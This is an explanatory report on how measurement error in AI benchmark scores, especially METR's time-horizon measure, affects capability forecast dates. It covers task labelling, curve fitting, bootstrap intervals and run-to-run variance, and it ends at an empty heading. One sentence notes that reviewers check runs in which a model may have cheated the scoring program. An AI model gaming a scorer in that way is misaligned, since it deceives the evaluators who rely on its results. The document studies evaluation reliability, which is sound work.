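# Measurement error in AI benchmark scores and human task-length labels, and its effect on forecast dates

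## How does a benchmark trend become a forecast date, and where does error enter?

A benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models and track progress over time. Forecasters plot each model's result against its release date, fit a line through the points, and extend the line to find the date when it reaches a level that matters to them, such as AI that can do a month of software work unaided. The accuracy of that date is limited by the accuracy of the numbers used to calculate it, and all of those numbers contain measurement error, the gap between a recorded value and the true one.

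The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit. It tracks each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person needs for it, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the best model had a horizon of about an hour and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

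METR's trend is the easiest one for tracing an error from a single task to a forecast date, because METR publishes much of its data and several outsiders have refitted it.

### The task suite

METR's task suite, the set of tasks on which it tests models, has contained 228 tasks since January 2026. They are grouped into 79 families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions gives the breakdown. Sixty-six are "software atomic actions", single decisions that take a person a few seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 157 come from HCAST, which ranges from looking up a fact on Wikipedia (one minute) to rewriting a slow trading simulation to run on a graphics processor (eight hours). The remaining five, from RE-Bench, are open-ended machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.

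No task in the suite is longer than about 30 hours, and tasks become scarce well below that length. The current version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them when it released that version. The best models have since reached the lengths at which tasks are scarce. Since May 2026, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

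### Timing people

The calculation has five steps. First, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. Each timed attempt is called a baseline, and the person who makes it is a baseliner. Baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and on the HCAST tasks they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being quick.

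To label a task's length, METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the n successful times (the nth root of their product). The geometric mean suits completion times because they differ by factors more than by fixed numbers of minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks. For those tasks, METR uses a value supplied by an expert.

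An invented example illustrates all five steps. Three baseliners finish a task in 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The geometric mean is 60 minutes, so the task gets the label "1 hour". An ordinary average would have given 70 minutes.

### Running the model

The model then attempts each task inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR chooses the scaffold by trying the model on a small separate group of tasks, then launches several independent runs on every task in the suite. Its web page gives six runs per task, while the March note gives typically eight. A run ends when the model submits an answer or reaches its limit on text or time, and a scoring program marks it as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then check the runs in which the model may have cheated the scoring program.

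Repeated runs are necessary because the same model can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. However, results vary less between runs than the phrase "succeeds half the time" suggests. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

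In the example, a model attempts each of four tasks eight times. It succeeds seven times on the 15-minute task, five times on the 1-hour task, three times on the 4-hour task and once on the 16-hour task.

### Fitting the success curve

The third step turns those passes and fails into a success curve, which gives the model's chance of success at each task length. METR uses the logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

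Here p is the chance of success, t is the task-length label and log is the natural logarithm. The fit chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Each task in a family of n tasks gets the weight 1/√n, so tasks from larger families count for less.

When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons at other success rates follow from the two together. For p to be 0.8, e^−x must equal 1/4, so x must equal log 4. Setting β(log h − log t) equal to log 4 and solving for t gives

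80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

and for any success rate p the horizon is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). In the 2025 paper Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15, a ratio of four, which corresponds to a β of about 1. A shallower curve pushes the two further apart, so a mistake in β moves the 80% horizon even where h is right.

The invented model's passes and failures are symmetric around 2 hours, with 15 minutes three halvings below and 16 hours three doublings above, so h is 2 hours. The best-fitting β is about 0.9, which gives an 80% horizon of 2 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.9), or about 26 minutes.

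Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon as the length at which the true success curve crosses the chosen rate, whatever shape that curve has. A logistic curve is one guess at the shape, and other reasonable guesses give different horizons from the same runs.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The steps so far don't use release dates, so METR found the steady exponential growth in the data and did not build it into the curves. Kwa and colleagues took the logarithm of each model's horizon and fitted a straight line to it against release date, by ordinary least squares. If the line rises by b per day, the doubling time D is (log 2)/b days.

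The estimated doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The interval comes from a bootstrap that redrew the task families, tasks and runs at random 10,000 times and repeated the calculation on each draw.

Suppose the invented model came out in January 2026, and two earlier models, from March and August 2025, had horizons of 30 minutes and 1 hour. The doubling time, D, is then five months.

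### From a doubling time to a date

The last step is short. Let H0 be the horizon at a starting date t0, and H* the horizon that the forecaster has chosen as a milestone. The milestone date is

t* = t0 + D·log2(H*/H0)

The base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining, and multiplying by D converts that number into time. A common milestone is 167 hours, one month of full-time work. Reaching it from 2 hours takes log2(83.5), or about 6.4, doublings. At five months each, they take 32 months, so the invented trend reaches the milestone in September 2028.

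Kwa and colleagues did the same calculation with real numbers. They started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and used a doubling time of 218 days. Reaching the 167-hour milestone takes eight doublings, which puts it 4.8 years after o1's release. They calculated that the date would be 0.6 years later if every horizon were really half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were really twice as long. The November 2026 figures, taken at face value, put the horizon at 27 hours, which is 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months, from 167 hours.

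The formula can also predict the horizon at a given date. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra started from a best horizon of about five hours and a rate of slightly under two doublings a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her median guess was a little higher, at 24 hours, in case the recent pace was faster than the long-run one. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was too cautious.

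### Where error enters

More tasks, runs or baseliners would reduce the random errors in METR's measurements but not the systematic ones. If the hired baseliners are slower than the professionals they represent, timing more of them would make the task-length estimates more precise, but the estimates would still be too long.

An error's effect on a forecast date depends partly on whether all models share it. If every label is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, which raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. This level error shifts the forecast date by exactly one doubling time. An error specific to one model moves a single point, which has little effect in the middle of the trend but much more at the end, where the forecaster may be taking H0 from that model. An error that grows or shrinks with release date is the worst kind because it tilts the line and so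 changes D, which is multiplied by the number of doublings still to come.

The choice of tasks introduces error before any model is run. Tasks with the same label differ widely in how hard they are for AI, so a sample that happens to include many easy ones raises the scores of the models that attempt them. Kwa and colleagues found that this random error is highly correlated between models, so they trusted the slope of the trend more than any single model's time horizon. METR regards the task distribution as its main source of uncertainty, and says it can often shift estimates by a factor of two in either direction. The error is only partly shared between models, though. When METR changed the suite in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because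 of the change in tasks.

When a model attempts the tasks, its score varies randomly between runs, and this error is specific to each model. The test set-up also introduces error at this stage, but that error is systematic, because a poorly suited scaffold lowers a model's score in every run. When METR ran five models on the same tasks under its old and new evaluation software, two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly better under the old software. A tight limit on text or time could lower every model's score, which would make the error partly shared.

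Error enters at the first step, in the length labels, and is both random and systematic. Random error arises because the handful of baseliners differ from one another, and systematic error arises partly because METR drops failed attempts. The fitted curve also depends on whether the labels scatter around the true lengths (classical error) or the true lengths scatter around the labels (Berkson error). All models are measured against the same labels, so they share much of this error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic labelling error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. The longest tasks are an exception, because most of their labels are estimates and mainly the newest models' horizons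 depend on them.

The curve fit adds its own error if the logistic shape is wrong. When METR tried reasonable alternatives, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35%.

The total error can be very large for a model near the top of the suite. Cotra notes that METR's 95% interval around Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months at the present pace in a forecast that starts from that model alone. The interval is also too narrow, because it accounts for the sampling of tasks and runs but not for error in the labels.

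### Precision is not relevance

More runs or better-timed baselines could make METR's horizon estimates more precise, but they would not settle whether the horizon describes real work. The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, which is not true of most jobs. The task-length labels also reflect how long newcomers take. When METR tried a few problems from its own code, the hired baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

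Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style time horizon estimates with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates are 33 times the horizon OpenAI sees on its own work and 41 times Google's. Those estimates were converted from a different index of AI ability, not measured by METR, so the exact ratios should be treated with some caution. But the gap is far larger than the factor of two that METR attributes to its choice of tasks, and it probably reflects the messiness of real work more than noise in the benchmark.

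## How uncertain is a score that rests on a small set of tasks?

A model's score on a benchmark is usually the share of tasks it passes. Another set of tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different share, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. To derive it, let p be the model's true success rate, and count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. A single result has mean p and variance p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p). The variances of independent results add, so the number of passes in n tasks has variance np(1−p). Dividing the number of passes by n gives the score and divides the variance by n². The square root of what remains is the standard error:

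SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is largest when the model's true pass rate is 50%. At that rate, it is 13.4 percentage points for 14 tasks, 3.3 points for 230 tasks (about the size of METR's suite) and 2.2 points for 500 tasks (the size of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so if a model passes half of 14 tasks, the interval for its true pass rate runs from 24% to 76%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks.

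### What the tasks are a sample of

The choice of tasks in METR's suite introduces error because researchers want to know how a model performs on tasks of that kind in general, not just on the 228 in the suite. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, set out the approach that later work on benchmark error bars starts from. At the time, AI developers mostly printed the highest score in bold and gave no error bars. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population". The average score over that population is the skill that the benchmark is meant to measure.

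In this framework, n is the number of tasks, however many times the model attempts each one. METR runs each model well over a thousand times across its 228 tasks, but extra runs reduce only the part of the error that comes from variation between runs of the same task.

METR did not draw its tasks at random from a larger set. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. It also had no rigid rule for what to include, and when it enlarged the suite that month, it concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Its intervals are therefore best read as showing how much a result would vary if METR built another suite in the same way. They don't cover the gap between such suites and other software work.

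### Related tasks

The formula above assumes that results on different tasks are independent, and benchmark tasks often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the tenth question on a passage adds less information than the first. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences:

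SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

Here s_i is the score on question i, s̄ is the mean score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays the same. If the results are identical, each group counts as one question.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models. On DROP, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, a ratio of 3.05, so the 9,622 questions provided about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

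METR's tasks fall into 79 families. If all families were the same size, and a model always either passed every task in a family or failed them all, the suite would give as much information as 79 independent tasks, and the standard error at a 50% success rate would be 5.6 percentage points. The real standard error is probably between that and 3.3 points, the value if all tasks were independent.

### Two models on the same tasks

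A comparison between two models can be more precise than the separate scores suggest. If both attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy selection raises both scores, and much of the luck cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Miller recommends taking the difference between the models on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. The variance of the average difference is

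Var(A − B) = (Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2Cov(s_A, s_B))/n

The last term reduces the error, and the reduction is larger when the models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If two models each pass half of 230 tasks, each score has a standard error of 3.3 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 4.7 points for the gap between them. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error of the gap is 3.3 points.

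Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference between two scores 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false positives. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference on each question. Its assumptions (uniformly distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5) imply 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727 questions. METR's suite has 228 tasks, less than a third of that number. If those tasks are independent, the same formula gives a smallest reliably detectable difference of 5 or 6 points.

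### When the usual interval is too narrow

The rule of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how well the rule works with few results. Small benchmarks are common because expert-written tasks are expensive. Each AIME competition has 15 maths problems, and MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning contests.

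Researchers simulated benchmarks with known true success rates. They drew 100 rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in total. For each dataset, they calculated intervals by several methods, then counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

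Part of the problem is that the analyst must estimate the standard error from the observed score, since the true rate is unknown. If a model passes all 14 tasks, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it passes 13, the interval runs from 79% to an impossible 106%. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly redrawing the observed results at random, were also too narrow. When all 14 results are passes, every redraw contains only passes, so the bootstrap interval also runs from 100% to 100%.

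Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternative intervals for a single score. The Wilson interval contains every success rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from p. For 13 passes out of 14, it runs from 69% to 99%. The Bayesian interval is based on the assumption that all success rates are equally likely before testing. After S passes in n tasks, the success rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For 14 passes out of 14, that is 78% to 99.8%.

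Miller's clustered and paired formulas rely on the same theorem, and in the simulations their intervals were also too narrow for small samples. With grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modeled the grouping worked at every sample size.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual formulas for benchmarks with thousands of questions but decline to say how many questions are enough. For a score on METR's whole suite, the error from using these formulas is probably small compared with the effect of task families. The error matters more for scores on subsets, and almost any large benchmark has some very small subsets. FrontierMath, for example, had about 300 problems in 23 categories, and a few of those categories had fewer than three problems.

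### From scores to time horizons

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, raised the problem of small subsets in METR's first suite. The leading models' time horizons rose through the one-to-four-hour range during 2025, but only 14 of the suite's 170 tasks were that long.

In one of the post's examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, but none of the six between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The fitted curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model passed more than half of the tasks just above that length. Failing all six longer tasks is weak evidence that the model can't do tasks of that length, since the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 0 to 39%.

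The estimate is less uncertain than the figure of 14 tasks suggests, because METR fits the success curve to tasks of every length. In the replies to the post, one reader described re-estimating the horizons using only tasks of similar length to each candidate horizon, which gave somewhat wider intervals and a similar trend. METR's extra precision comes from assuming a logistic curve, so it is justified only to the extent that the assumption holds.

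Modest errors in a score produce large errors in a time horizon. Another reply lists overall scores on METR's tasks of about 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's, so a five-point difference in score corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At a score of 75% on 170 tasks, a 95% interval extends 6.5 points either way, which corresponds to 1.3 doublings, or a factor of 2.5. This calculation is crude because it ignores task families and weights, but the result is close to the factor of two that METR has usually found.

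### METR's bootstrap

METR calculates its 95% intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates building a new task suite by resampling the existing one. As METR describes it, the program first draws 79 families at random, with replacement, from the suite's 79, so some appear two or three times and about 29, on average, don't appear at all. It then draws tasks in the same way within each chosen family, and runs within each chosen task. Next it recalculates the family weights, fits the success curve to the resampled results and records the horizon. The program repeats this thousands of times, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded horizons are the ends of the interval.

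Drawing whole families serves the same purpose as Miller's clustered formula, since related tasks come in or drop out together.

When METR first measured Opus 4.5, it reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's January note, a researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper explained that these limits should be taken at face value. If the tasks were redrawn many times, 2.5% of the redraws would pick tasks hard enough for the code to return a horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes. The researcher had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

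### Why the upper end moves furthest

Opus 4.5's interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, even when both distances are expressed as ratios to the estimate, while the intervals for weaker models do not. The table compares several models' intervals. Opus 4.5's first-suite figures come from METR's January note, Opus 4.6's from Cotra, and the rest from METR's announcement of the current suite.

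| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Factor below | Factor above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | First | 5.4 min | 2.5 to 10.3 min | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | First | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | First | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Current | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
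| Claude Opus 4.6 | Current | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The cause is saturation, meaning that a model passes most of the hardest tasks in a suite. Estimating the task length at which success falls to 50% requires failures on long tasks, and Opus 4.6 has few. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

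Some bootstrap draws contain extra copies of the tasks the model fails. In those draws, the curve crosses 50% at a length where the suite still has plenty of tasks, and the model's successes there keep the estimate from falling much further. Other draws omit most of the failures, so the model passes more than half of even the longest tasks. The curve then crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, at a point that depends entirely on the curve's assumed shape. The upper end of Opus 4.6's interval is more than twice the length of any task it attempted.

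Beyond the last tasks, the steepness of the curve, β, has a large effect. Suppose a model passes 60% of 16-hour tasks and the suite contains nothing longer. Putting those values into the success curve gives

h = 16 × 1.5^(1/β) hours

The horizon is 25 hours with a β of 0.9 and 62 hours with a β of 0.3. If the model had passed exactly half of the 16-hour tasks, the horizon would be 16 hours for any β.

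Failing very easy tasks can raise a strong model's horizon, because those failures make the fitted curve shallower. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Adding more long tasks to a suite lowers the upper end of the interval around a score. METR credits its larger suite for the narrower interval around Opus 4.5 in the table. About three weeks later, METR added Opus 4.6, and its interval was wide again.

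Measuring horizons at very high success rates takes far more tasks. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. With only 14 tasks, a model whose true success rate was 99% would pass all of them 87% of the time. Slightly better or worse models would usually pass all of them too.

### Removing the public tasks

The problem statements and solutions of 34 of METR's 228 tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench problems. A model could have seen those solutions in training, so METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

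Nearly all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench. On four of the five RE-Bench problems, the share of runs that passed rose between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100%.

The available evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 was not trained on the published solutions, although such training would produce this pattern. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. These are all optimisation problems, and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other tasks of that type. METR treats the scores as legitimate and suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can move a result.

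If so, this is the same sampling error that the bootstrap measures. Five of the suite's 31 longest tasks come from RE-Bench and favour a model that is good at optimisation, which five other eight-hour problems might not do. The weighting probably adds to the effect, because each RE-Bench problem appears to be its own family and so counts in full, while a task from a family of 16 counts a quarter as much. The private-only estimate of about seven hours is also well inside the interval METR had already published.

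### Comparing models with wide intervals

On the current suite, the intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap from about 5 to 12 hours, but this overlap is a poor guide to whether one model is better than the other. METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so each interval includes all the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, even though both models attempted the same ones. METR notes that because models' results are correlated, comparisons between them have somewhat less error than you would expect from the separate intervals.

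Miller's paired formula, applied to the logarithms of the horizons, gives an idea of how much smaller the uncertainty in a comparison is when two models are tested on the same tasks. Suppose each model's horizon has an interval of a factor of two either way. If their errors were independent, the ratio of the horizons would be uncertain by a factor of 2.7 either way. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the factor is 2, and with a correlation of 0.8 it is about 1.55. An analyst could measure the ratio's uncertainty directly by redrawing the tasks many times, fitting both models to the same tasks each time, and recording the ratio.

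GPT-4o scored significantly better with METR's old evaluation software than with the new in a paired test across the same tasks, even though the intervals around its two horizon estimates overlap for most of their length. METR estimated the model's horizon at 9.2 minutes (4.2 to 18.1) with the old software and 6.0 minutes (2.8 to 12.4) with the new.

Pairing helps less when two models are good at different things. The public tasks raised Opus 4.6's horizon far more than other models', so that part of the error doesn't cancel when Opus 4.6 is compared with another model. Even for comparisons, METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best, since even a 20% increase is only about a quarter of a doubling.

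## How much does a score change when the same model is tested again?

A model that attempts the same tasks twice, with the same scaffold and settings, usually gets two different scores. The standard deviation across repeated runs is typically one or two percentage points on a benchmark with 500 tasks, and five or more on a benchmark with 30.

### Why identical tests give different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

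In practice, the text still varies at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

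The same model can give different answers to the same question because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the two 4s are added first, the sum is 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a model's answer can depend on how many other people are using it.

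When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slowed a separate speed test from 26 seconds to 42. Evaluators who use a model through a company's servers can't apply the fix themselves. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that most providers either don't let users set the random seed, the number that determines the random choices, or don't keep results repeatable when their infrastructure changes.

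Rounding changes the text only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but such near-ties are often present when reasoning models generate text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 set-ups when the chips used a common 16-bit number format. Accuracy would vary about as much if a coin flip decided whether each answer was right. With a 32-bit format, which rounds much less, the standard deviation was zero. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation with the 16-bit format was about one point.

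Small differences matter more for agents, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. In two runs at temperature zero, a model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug in the web framework Django, then phrased its next sentence differently. In one run it first searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, while in the other it first searched the whole directory and solved the task.

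### How far scores move

Scores on small maths benchmarks vary the most. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The higher figures are probably gaps between the best and worst repeats, because a test of 30 independent questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. But even a standard deviation of 5 points can make random variation look like improvement. The gains that several new training methods had reported on AIME'24 fell within the spread of the original model's scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten repeats.

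Averages over fewer repeats still vary noticeably. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) ran one model 128 times on each AIME'24 problem and divided the runs into 16 groups of eight. The groups' average scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5.7 points (2.0 × √8) for a single repeat.

The largest rerun study of agents is by Bjarnason and colleagues. They tested 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. The standard deviation between repeats ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and the best and worst of ten repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation. They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement 80% of the time takes about nine repeats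 of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

A model's overall score can stay fairly stable even when many of its results on individual tasks change. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature zero and found that 113 of 980 tasks had changed between pass and fail. If each change was equally likely to go either way, the changes together would typically move the overall score by only about one point. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), an agent's reward on a single task varied by 7 to 13 points between runs on average, but overall scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points and the ranking of eight agents barely changed.

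This cancellation doesn't happen in a test with only one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a program that predicts flight delays and measured how much they improved it. They tested six pairings of agent and model, with 52 runs each. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was larger than the full range of the six pairings' averages. When they compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

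### Dividing the variance between tasks and runs

Suppose that a model attempts each of n tasks K times, and that its true success rate on task i is p_i. A single run of that task has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and averaging K independent runs divides this by K. The success rates also differ between tasks, which adds the variance of p_i. Averaging over n tasks divides the total by n:

Var(score) = [Var(p_i) + mean(p_i(1 − p_i))/K]/n

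The standard error is the square root of this. More runs reduce only the second term in the brackets, while more tasks reduce both.

GPT-5 always passed about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on each mixed task is 50%, its average success rate across all the tasks is also 50%. Two thirds of the tasks are then 0.5 away from the average, so Var(p_i) is 2/3 × 0.25, or 0.167. Only results on the mixed third vary between runs, so the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) is 1/3 × 0.25, or 0.083. The table gives the resulting standard errors for 14 tasks, which is how many one-to-four-hour tasks METR's first suite had, and for 28 tasks.

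| Runs per task | Standard error, 14 tasks | Standard error, 28 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4 points | 9.4 points |
| 6 | 11.4 points | 8.0 points |
| Unlimited | 10.9 points | 7.7 points |

Adding tasks improves precision more than repeating runs on the same tasks. Twenty-one tasks with one run each would give the same precision as 14 tasks with unlimited runs. Six runs on each of 14 tasks would give a standard error of 11.4 points, while the same 84 runs spread over 84 different tasks would give 5.5. The 50% assumption also makes reruns look more effective. If GPT-5's success rates on the mixed third were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, even unlimited runs would only reduce the standard error to 11.8 points.

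METR's wider data show the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If success had depended only on the model and the task's length, the figure would have been about 60%. Because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty, a few runs usually show whether a model can do a task, and further runs add little information.

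Reruns reduce error more on some benchmarks than on others. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) used 64 runs per question to estimate the share of variance that comes from differences between questions. The share was about 70% on FRAMES, a test of retrieval and reasoning, close to the 67% in the GPT-5 example. It was 30% for GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA, a test for general assistants, so unlimited reruns would cut the standard error by 45% compared with a single run.

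Error bars from reruns alone leave out the variance between tasks. In the GPT-5 example with 14 tasks and six runs each, they would show a standard error of 3.1 points instead of the full 11.4. For this reason, *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) warns readers not to treat its rerun figures as confidence intervals. The sample sizes that Bjarnason and colleagues calculated likewise apply only to differences on those 500 tasks, not on coding tasks in general.

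Lowering the temperature isn't a good way to remove the variation between runs. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test where a model's success rates on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its rate was above 50% and always gets it wrong otherwise. The variation between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and no number of reruns can reduce that. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. In one scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues used, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

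### When reruns help more

Reruns are more useful for comparing two models on the same tasks, because much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. If two models' success rates matched on each of the 14 tasks in the GPT-5 example, any difference between their scores would come entirely from variation between runs. The standard error of that difference would be 10.9 points with one run per task and 4.5 with six.

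Real models are less alike, but *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that run noise is usually larger than task noise in such comparisons. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. If an analyst runs each problem once and ignores the fact that both models answered the same problems, two typical models that each solve about half of them must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging many runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. The analysis doesn't adjust for groups of related questions, so the real thresholds may be higher on benchmarks with many such groups.

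### When runs are not independent

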